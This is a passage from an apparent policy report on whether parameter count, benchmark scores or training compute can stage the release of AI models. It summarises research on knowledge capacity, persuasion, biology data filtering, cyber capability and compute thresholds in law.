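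The ratio is much higher for later models. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored higher on GPQA Diamond (36 percent against 31) and on LMArena (1,286 against 1,275). If the figure for GPT-4 is right, Gemma 2 had about one sixty-seventh as many parameters, a reduction several times larger than the density trend would predict for one year. These ratios vary so much with the choice of models that no single pair can confirm a doubling time.

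### How far a home computer trails the frontier

Density also affects how soon people can run today's best capabilities on their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on one gaming graphics card are 6 to 12 months behind the best models. That range falls within the 5 to 22 months it had earlier estimated for open-weight models of any size, so limiting the comparison to small models did not noticeably lengthen the delay.

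The length of the delay depends on the test. The table uses Epoch AI's data to show the first single-card model that matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

| Measure | GPT-4o | First single-card model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview, 56% | 6.5 months |
| Intelligence Index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 32 | 6.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74% | DeepSeek's 14B and 32B students, 74% | 8 months |
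| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 | 10 months |

The delay is longest on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and the index but had an LMArena rating of only 1,169. Given the gap between the two models' ratings, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 73 percent of the time. This fits Epoch AI's warning about tuning to benchmarks, although an experimental reasoning model may also be unpleasant to chat with.

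The delays in the table limit what a developer can gain by staging a release. If it withholds a large model's weights for a year because of the model's general capability, other developers will probably have released a comparable model that runs on home computers by then. A wait of two or three months, like those between the last GPT-2 releases, is still shorter than any delay in the table.

### Why facts take up parameters

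A model can solve any number of multiplication problems with one procedure, so a developer that finds a shorter procedure or a better way to teach it can fit the same skill into fewer parameters. Arbitrary facts cannot be compressed this way. A museum's name does not indicate the year it opened, so a model must either store that year in its weights or guess.

Information theory puts a number on this. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits. If a museum could have opened in any of 200 years, the right year takes 7.6 bits. A thousand unrelated museums take a thousand times as much, however clever the training. If a model stores k bits per parameter, then

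number of facts ≤ k · N / bits per fact

At 2 bits per parameter, storing one opening year takes about four parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters can store at most 260 million opening years.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge models store per parameter, using made-up biographies so that the exact amount of information in the training text was known. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter in a form they could use to answer new questions. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is higher because it measures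 raw memorisation, which is less demanding than storing a fact so that the model can use it in other contexts.

These are upper limits, and how close a model gets to them depends on its training. The models in *Physics of Language Models* needed training text that stated each fact 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and they stored 1 bit when the text stated each fact 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each good fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much of the good material as they did without the junk. Putting the name of the source website at the start of each document made up much of the loss, because the models learned which sites contained the good material. Better training can therefore increase how much a small model stores until it reaches its limit.

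The experiments also bear on which parameters to count and how precisely a model stores them. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as many facts. Compressing models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce their storage capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits after training cut it by more than half. Someone who shrinks a downloaded model to fit a laptop may lose more of its knowledge than of its other abilities.

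The two smallest SmolLM2 models roughly illustrate the effect. The 135-million-parameter model answered 4.1 percent of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, according to Hugging Face's *SmoLLM2 135M*, and the 360-million-parameter model answered 16.9 percent, according to its own Hugging Face card. On HellaSwag, the smaller model scored 42.1 percent and the larger one 54.5 percent, a much smaller relative gain, though guessing alone earns points on that test. The larger model answered about four times as many trivia questions correctly with only 2.7 times the parameters, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

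### Testing many models on obscure facts

If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space in a model, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows, and models of the same size should know about as much as each other regardless of when they were released. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tested both predictions in April 2026 with a set of 1,400 questions called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. The questions range from the capital of Portugal to the opening years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists.

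Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty, using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next smaller model does not. The hardest level contains the questions that all six got wrong. A model's score is the average of its results on the seven levels, and Li fitted a straight line to scores and sizes:

score = α · log₁₀ N + β

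The revised version of the study fits this line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its score, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and 86 percent of estimates were within a factor of 3.

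Li then added release dates to the equation to test whether newer models score higher than older ones of the same size. If density on this test doubled every 3.5 months, a new model would match a model twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Scores at a given size would then rise by α · log₁₀ 2 every 3.5 months, or about 1.3 points a month and 15 points a year. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. The table compares Li's test with ordinary benchmarks.

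| Test | Models | R² with size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

Size predicts scores less well on tests that depend more on reasoning, and models of a given size improve faster on those tests. At a rate of 2 points a month, a new model scores 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size from a year earlier.

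Among the mixture-of-experts models, R² was 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active ones, as one would expect if all the experts store facts. Letting a model reason before answering raised its score by only 2.3 points on average.

Li's way of choosing questions probably makes the relationship with size look stronger than it is. He dropped the roughly 15 percent of questions that a smaller sorting model got right and a larger one got wrong. Larger models therefore tend to do better on the remaining questions, at least among the six sorting models. SimpleQA was not built this way and has nearly the same R², but that comparison included only ten models.

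### The critique and the revision

Li's first version attracted attention for its estimates of closed models' parameter counts, including 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

One problem was that many questions had no clear answer. Of the 1,400 questions, 131 were flagged, including a quarter of those about researchers, because several people or places shared a name or the official answer was wrong. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the official answer is "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson. On another question, a model is marked wrong for answering that the computer scientist Dan Suciu works on databases, the subject of his best-known work.

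The other problem was in the scoring. Li's first version took away a point for each wrong answer and none for a refusal, so a model that gave wrong answers instead of refusing could get a negative score on a level. The paper stated that negative scores stood, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which refuse less often when they don't have the right answer. It raised the average from −0.39 to about 0.05 for models with under 1 billion parameters, and from 0.51 to 0.57 for models with over 500 billion.

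Raising the small models' scores made the line flatter, and on a flatter line the same gain in score implies a bigger jump in size. With the adjustment, an extra 0.1 in score meant 4.8 times the parameters, compared with 2.3 times without it. The effect is largest for closed models that score higher than any open one, because their sizes are estimated by extending the line beyond the data. Removing the adjustment also lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. After fixing both problems, the critics put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They do not believe the new figure either, and take the change as a sign that the method can't give reliable sizes for closed models.

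In the revision, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the adjustment no longer matters. He also dropped 89 ambiguous questions, which raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910. He now gives ranges for closed models and describes the method as coarse. He estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, however, a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that answers wrongly, and worse than one that guesses and is sometimes right. The revised method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model's more frequent refusals and treats the 236 billion figure as a minimum. A developer could make a model look smaller than it is by having it refuse more often, so factual recall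 would be a poor substitute for a parameter count that the developer reports honestly.

The finding that newer models store no more facts than older ones of the same size still held after the critique. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the calculation with and without the scoring adjustment, allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and removed the models Li had used to sort the questions. In every version, the change over time was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction, far below the 1.2 points that the density trend would imply on that scale.

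Li presented this as a falsification of the density trend, but the critics disagree on that point. Xiao and colleagues measured density on MMLU and on tests of logic, mathematics and programming, and never claimed that it would rise for rare facts. Li's own figures for GPQA Diamond show small models improving quickly. Benjamin and Lawrence have separate doubts about the trend, including whether it merely reflects more compute, but Li's test can't resolve them. Benjamin and Lawrence also point out that the trend would eventually have to stop for pure recall, since a parameter can hold only a limited number of bits.

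They also accept Li's result on total and active parameters, but note that the active counts in the sample lie close together, mostly between 10 and 40 billion, which makes them look like worse predictors than they are. The typical error in the estimated size was only about 13 percent larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Still, a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters stored about as many facts as a dense model of that size would.

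### Facts a model can look up

Parameter count thus dependably tracks only how many obscure facts a model can recall without help. A model that can search doesn't need to recall them. For example, it can look up the year a museum opened and use it in its answer, even if its parameters don't store that year.

A small model can look up facts without the internet. A 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, and a laptop has room for hundreds of times as much text. Anyone who downloads a small model can give it a searchable copy of Wikipedia and a collection of textbooks. Disk space costs far less than the fast memory that parameters need, so it makes little sense to buy a larger model just to store most published facts.

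Searching takes skill, and small models differ widely in it. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model was far worse at using software tools than Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is about the same size. That difference comes from training, so small models get better at searching as training methods improve. Better training does not remove the limit on how many facts they can store.

Stored knowledge still has some advantages over search. A model can't look something up unless it has learned that it exists, and a large model may connect two facts that a smaller one would never search for together. Someone who searches for Cape Simpson also has to work out which of the three capes the question refers to. Each search takes time and fills part of the limited text a model can read at once, which matters more when a task requires hundreds of scattered details. Some knowledge also isn't on any page the model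 can access.

A search company can log or block suspicious queries, but it can't tell when a model draws a fact from its own weights or a local copy. A developer deciding whether to publish a small model should therefore test it with a search tool and a local library as well as without them. If the model does much better with them, its low parameter count has mainly limited how many facts it can store, and users can easily make up for that by supplying the same tools.

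## General capability and usefulness for misuse

The premise of relevance is that whatever grows with parameter count also makes misuse easier. It links general capability, which is how well a model does across a wide range of tasks, to usefulness for misuse, which is how much the model helps someone do a specific harmful thing. The two tend to rise together over large differences in capability, but training that targets one subject can change a model's usefulness for a particular harm while leaving its size and general scores almost the same.

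### Two models of the same size

In their report on GPT-2's release, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare "the misusability of two large language models" that are good at different things, especially when users can fine-tune both. They suggested comparing the time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given quality with and without a model. By that standard, usefulness for misuse depends on the person as well as the model. A language model saves an experienced propagandist time, but it also lets someone who doesn't speak the audience's language produce text they couldn't have written before.

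Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. The taxonomy lists six attacker traits that a test should specify: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. None of these is a property of the model, so neither a parameter count nor a benchmark score can account for them.

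Solaiman and colleagues gave the example of GROVER, which generated believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, although GPT-2's more general training could make it easier to misuse in other ways. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*) gave GROVER the same architecture as GPT-2 and built it in three of GPT-2's four sizes. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages of every kind.

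GROVER had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of the same size on news articles from April 2019, the month after GROVER's training data ended. The difference was more than 5 points at both 124 and 355 million parameters. GROVER had also learned to connect an article's text with its headline, date, authors and website, so a user could specify these and get a matching article. Supplying these details lowered its perplexity by a further 0.6 to 0.9 points.

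Zellers and colleagues also asked people to rate the trustworthiness of articles from 1 to 3. Articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and rewrites of them by the largest GROVER model averaged 2.42. Its rewrites of ordinary news scored lower than the originals. The raters saw no articles by GPT-2, so the argument that GROVER was better at fake news depends on its perplexity and on how easily a user could direct it. Still, a rule based on size would treat the two models as equals, as AI21 did when it justified releasing HAIM.

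### Persuasion

In 2019, OpenAI worried that AI models could write believable text, and worried more that such text would change people's minds. Researchers have since measured directly whether it does.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then asked how much they agreed with a position on the issue. The researchers fine-tuned all the open-weight base models on the same general instructions so that differences in post-training would not obscure the effect of size.

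A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the parameter count:

gain in persuasion = 1.26 · ln(N₂/N₁)

Each doubling of the parameter count therefore adds 1.26 × 0.693, or 0.87 points. The premise of spacing requires this constant gain per doubling. The researchers call this pattern sharply diminishing returns because each doubling takes twice as many extra parameters as the one before for the same gain.

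Among the more capable models, size mattered less than the formula suggests. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although the formula predicts a gain of 4.7 points between 7 billion parameters and 300 billion, the researchers' cautious guess for the size of the two larger models. With only 30 messages from each model, comparisons between two models are imprecise, so this result doesn't show that the three were equally persuasive.

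Hackenburg and colleagues then asked why larger models were more persuasive. They gave each message one point for being readable, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or less persuaded nobody, and the frontier models already scored three. When the researchers controlled for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion.

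This analysis was not planned in advance, and models that complete the task also tend to be larger, so the effects of size and task completion are hard to separate. The version published in 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, calls task completion only a potential mediator. If this explanation is right, increasing a model's size makes its short messages more persuasive until it can reliably write what the user asked for, and makes very little difference after that. The GPT-2 survey showed a similar levelling off in credibility.

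A second project tested conversations, which are more persuasive than single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured scale by training compute instead of parameters. The table compares the effect of scale with those of other changes.

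| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute | +3.19 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | +2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

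The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, so post-training affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute would. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which by rough estimates took 5 and 12 times as much compute to train.

In these experiments, a small model matched a large one with the help of a second model that scored its replies. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The trend for uniformly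 trained models predicts a similar gain, 3.1 points, from increasing the parameter count from 8 to 405 billion on the same training text.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This claim goes further than the experiment. Fine-tuning the open-weight models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. The improvement came from having a much larger model choose the replies. Someone with only a laptop would need a smaller model to choose them, which the experiment didn't test. The owner of a large model can use the same method, so the larger of two models may still be more persuasive when both use it. But because of this method, withholding the large model protects less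 against someone who puts more work into the small one.

The number of checkable claims a model made accounted for much of the difference between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. A later project supports this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with, among others, 56 elite debaters. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters and averaged 294 words a message, compared with the debaters' 54. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters further coaching and restricted the models to messages of human length at human speed. The models then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage disappeared.

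The 2026 project's results suggest that limited factual memory may hinder persuasion less than one would expect, although the project did not include small models. Across 13 experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. A small model that makes errors where it lacks knowledge might therefore persuade almost as well as if its claims were accurate, and it can write at least as fast as a large model.

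All these experiments paid people to read a message or hold a conversation, and few people would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot without being paid. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Biology

Persuasion draws on general writing ability, which every language model learns. Hazardous scientific knowledge comes from a much smaller set of documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Removing them while keeping the model's size fixed shows how much its hazardous knowledge depends on the training data alone.

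O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, all with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on biological subjects that could help someone cause harm. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The gentler filter used a small language model to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

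The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer, for example, is right 46 percent of the time on the original test. So the researchers made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and another in which the model judges each answer separately. The table shows the average score on these two versions next to the average on four general benchmarks. Training had a long first phase and a short final one with better text, and the researchers varied the filter in each.

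| Filter in first phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous-knowledge test | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Gentle | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Gentle | Gentle | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Gentle | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Guessing gets 25 percent of the hazardous-knowledge questions right. The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above that, and the filtered models scored 4.9 to 6.0 points above it. Filtering removed about 60 to 67 percent of the knowledge the test could detect, while general scores changed by between −0.5 and +1.8 points.

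All five models have the same number of parameters, took nearly the same compute to train and have similar general scores. A release rule based on any of these measures would put them in the same stage, even though one contains considerably more knowledge of a dangerous subject. The models differ only in their training documents, so neither size nor the amount of training can explain the gap.

Users of an open-weight model may also try to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the models further on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. The researchers concede that this is not very much, and that anyone able to do that much training could probably do more. They expect collecting good enough text to be harder than the training.

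The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering did not stop them from using information they were given. As with other facts, a user can supply what the model lacks. But a user who has already found the right document can also read it, so the model adds less than if it had supplied the knowledge itself.

The experiment has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size, so they couldn't determine whether larger models could piece together missing knowledge from related subjects. They also stopped training early, so their models are weaker than other open-weight models of the same size. Finally, multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, which is only part of what someone would need to do harm.

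Filtering also does not work for every kind of misuse. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. If so, filtering would do little to stop people from using models for persuasion.

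Results from commercial models are harder to interpret because developers rarely publish their size or training data. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology lab work and troubleshooting before the release, and that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

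On this test, withholding the closed model's weights kept back very little capability that the open model lacked. But the best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and when scores are that close, a test may miss differences that would matter in a longer, less predictable task. The 1.2-point gap also doesn't show how much either model would help someone with no laboratory experience.

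### Cyberattacks

Finding and exploiting software flaws depends more on general programming ability than on a particular set of documents, so one might expect cyber capability to follow general capability closely. The comparisons between open-weight and closed models mostly fit this expectation, though the delays differ.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January on its general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October it reported that the best open-weight model for cyber capability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

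Open-weight models therefore seem further behind in cyber capability than in general capability. The evidence is weak, since the two results are five months apart and involve different models. The general lag also changes over time, and Epoch AI had put it at about three months in October 2025.

Comparing one model on different tasks avoids that problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, soon after its release in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February 2026. On longer exercises, which require many steps in a simulated network, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025. Its lag in "cyber capability" thus varied by three months with the length of the task, about as much as Epoch AI's cyber and general results differ.

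Tests on isolated code probably make small models look more useful for security research than they are. In such a test, a model gets a short piece of code with a flaw in it and has to identify the flaw. In real work, someone first has to find that piece among perhaps millions of lines, most of which are fine. A model that can identify the flaw in the test might also raise false alarms about thousands of harmless passages, all of which somebody would have to check.

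AISI's results are consistent with this objection, because the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, fell further behind on the longer tasks. But GLM-5.2 is very large, so the results don't settle it. A good harness prevented most of the empty runs in Wang and Huang's tests of small models. A program that splits a large body of code into short pieces and gives them to the model one at a time could likewise do part of the search, but it wouldn't remove the false alarms.

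A model behind the frontier can still help an attacker. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. In this case, whether an attack arrives before the update matters more to a defender than how far the model lags behind the best closed model.

### What a general measure still predicts

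Despite these cases, a developer that ignores general capability and tests only for specific harms loses useful information. Zhang points out that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make the best models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. A model that can follow a long plan, use tools and correct its mistakes can also apply those abilities to harmful work.

Results in cyber security and persuasion support the link between general capability and usefulness for misuse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, software engineering and science as well as on cyber tasks. It concluded that the model probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release, but significantly less than the strongest American closed models. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same chat training,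 each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points, and larger models also made more accurate claims.

Correlation across all models is a weaker guide when a developer has to decide about one of them. Suppose general capability and usefulness for some harm have a correlation r. With a straight-line relationship, models with the same general score still vary in their usefulness for that harm, and

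spread at a given score = √(1 − r²) × spread among all models

Even if general capability and usefulness for misuse had a very strong correlation of r = 0.9, the standard deviation in usefulness for misuse among models with the same general score would be 44 percent of that across all models. A developer that knows only the general score could therefore greatly misjudge how useful a model is for misuse.

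The persuasion experiments show that the relationship depends heavily on which models one compares. Hackenburg and colleagues also separately analyzed models with their developers' own post-training. The largest used about 360 times as much training compute as the smallest, yet persuasion rose by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, which was not statistically different from zero. This estimate is imprecise, but it was significantly lower than the one for models with identical chat training. A developer choosing between two finished products is also comparing models whose post-training usually differs.

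General capability scores are most informative about misuse when they are very low. A model that can't write a coherent message on the right subject won't persuade anyone, and one that loses track after a few steps can't carry out a long attack on its own. But narrow training can make a model good at one kind of task while its general score stays low. A general score for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, for example, would not have shown its strength in mathematics, and it could similarly miss the abilities of a model distilled for a harmful task.

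The filtered biology models show the opposite error, since a general score would make them seem more dangerous than they are. A developer can catch both errors by testing directly for the harm it is worried about. For an open-weight release, it would also have to test versions fine-tuned to cause that harm and given suitable tools, since people who want to misuse the model can do the same.

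## Training compute and loss as stage boundaries

Training compute and pretraining loss are the closest replacements for parameter count. A developer can estimate both before anyone tests the finished model. Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, and loss also depends on the quality of the text. Several governments have written compute into law, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed loss as the basis for limits that all developers would share.

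### What compute counts

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The table gives the same calculation for some other models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
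| Gopher | 280B | 0.3T | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Hypothetical small model | 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 18T | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

A staged release ordered by parameter count would have put Chinchilla well before Gopher, although Chinchilla is more capable. Training compute puts the two in the right order, but only by a small margin. It also avoids some of the ambiguity in counting parameters. A layer that runs three times per token uses three times as much compute, and pruning experts at the end of training doesn't reduce the compute already used to train them.

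But even within one recipe, a model trained with more compute can have a higher loss. Doubling the training text raises compute as much as doubling the model's size, but in the loss formula each further doubling of text lowers a small model's loss by less. With the corrected constants, the formula gives the 8-billion-parameter model in the table a higher loss than Chinchilla, even though it used more compute.

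The errors are larger when comparing models from different developers. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, and trained it with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 scored 59.1 percent on GPQA Diamond and Llama scored 51.1 percent.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses both size and compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models have extra duties, such as testing them, reducing the risks found and reporting serious incidents. An annex lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, followed by the training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. Compute is the only criterion that creates a presumption of systemic risk. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer has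 to argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and can change the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act can require notice this early because developers allocate computing time in advance, before any test scores are available.

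President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also used both parameter count and training compute. It defined powerful models partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the parameter count in SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. It also requires a state agency to review the definition every year, starting in 2027.

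New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same training compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a model above that threshold, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

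None of these laws requires developers to release models in stages. The thresholds determine which models get more scrutiny, and in *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that they should be used this way. Compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it easily, outsiders can check it against hardware and spending, and nobody can reduce it much without giving something up. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter and to base a developer's obligations on closer study of the model.

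In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones, and to techniques that improve a model after most of the training compute has been used. She would set any threshold relative to current models and combine it with other measures of risk.

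The two positions are closer than they seem, since a filter can flag many harmless models by mistake if closer study follows. The developers of those models only have to do some extra testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer study.

Recent evidence suggests that the second kind of error is common. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but models below 10²⁶ operations don't meet the law's definition of one. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above the threshold. A threshold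 of 10²⁶ may therefore catch the largest models but miss many that are nearly as capable.

### Reasoning, time to think and distillation

Reasoning training adds far more capability per operation than one would expect from the 6ND formula. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek reports that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.79 million it took to train V3. SB 53 counts the hours used to train R1, but they add little to the total.

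Training compute doesn't include the compute spent while a model is in use. Inkling 2 Small does roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations on a 150,000-token task, and a user could let it work a hundred times as long without changing its training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that paying for more computation per question undermines thresholds on training compute, because it can let a model below the threshold match one above it. But he also argues that if the best performance requires a lot of computation for every task, publishing a model's weights gives less to people who can't afford to run it that way. This somewhat reduces the concern about the average downloader, though not about a well-funded one.

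Distillation creates a different gap, since the student's total leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. If the 800,000 training samples averaged 5,000 tokens, the fine-tuning used 4 billion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰

This is about 0.02 percent of what Alibaba had spent on the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but it was enough to beat Alibaba's tuned version by 15 points on GPQA Diamond.

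A recital of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute. In this example, the teacher would have needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to generate the samples, which adds another 0.01 percent to the student's total. Counting all of the teacher's pretraining would nearly double that total to 6.8 × 10²⁴, still below even the European threshold. It would also be a strange way to count, because one teacher can train a thousand students and the full amount would be counted for each of them.

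New York's original clause was better because it took into account which model the student had learned from. It still would not have covered this student, because the teacher was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Applying such a clause also requires knowing the teacher's training compute, and a company that trains on the output of a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know that figure.

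Distillation gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B better results than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the computing time. A developer that wants to stay under a compute limit can therefore use distillation without losing performance, provided that a suitable teacher model exists. So compute is harder to game than parameter count only for developers who train from scratch.

### Effective compute

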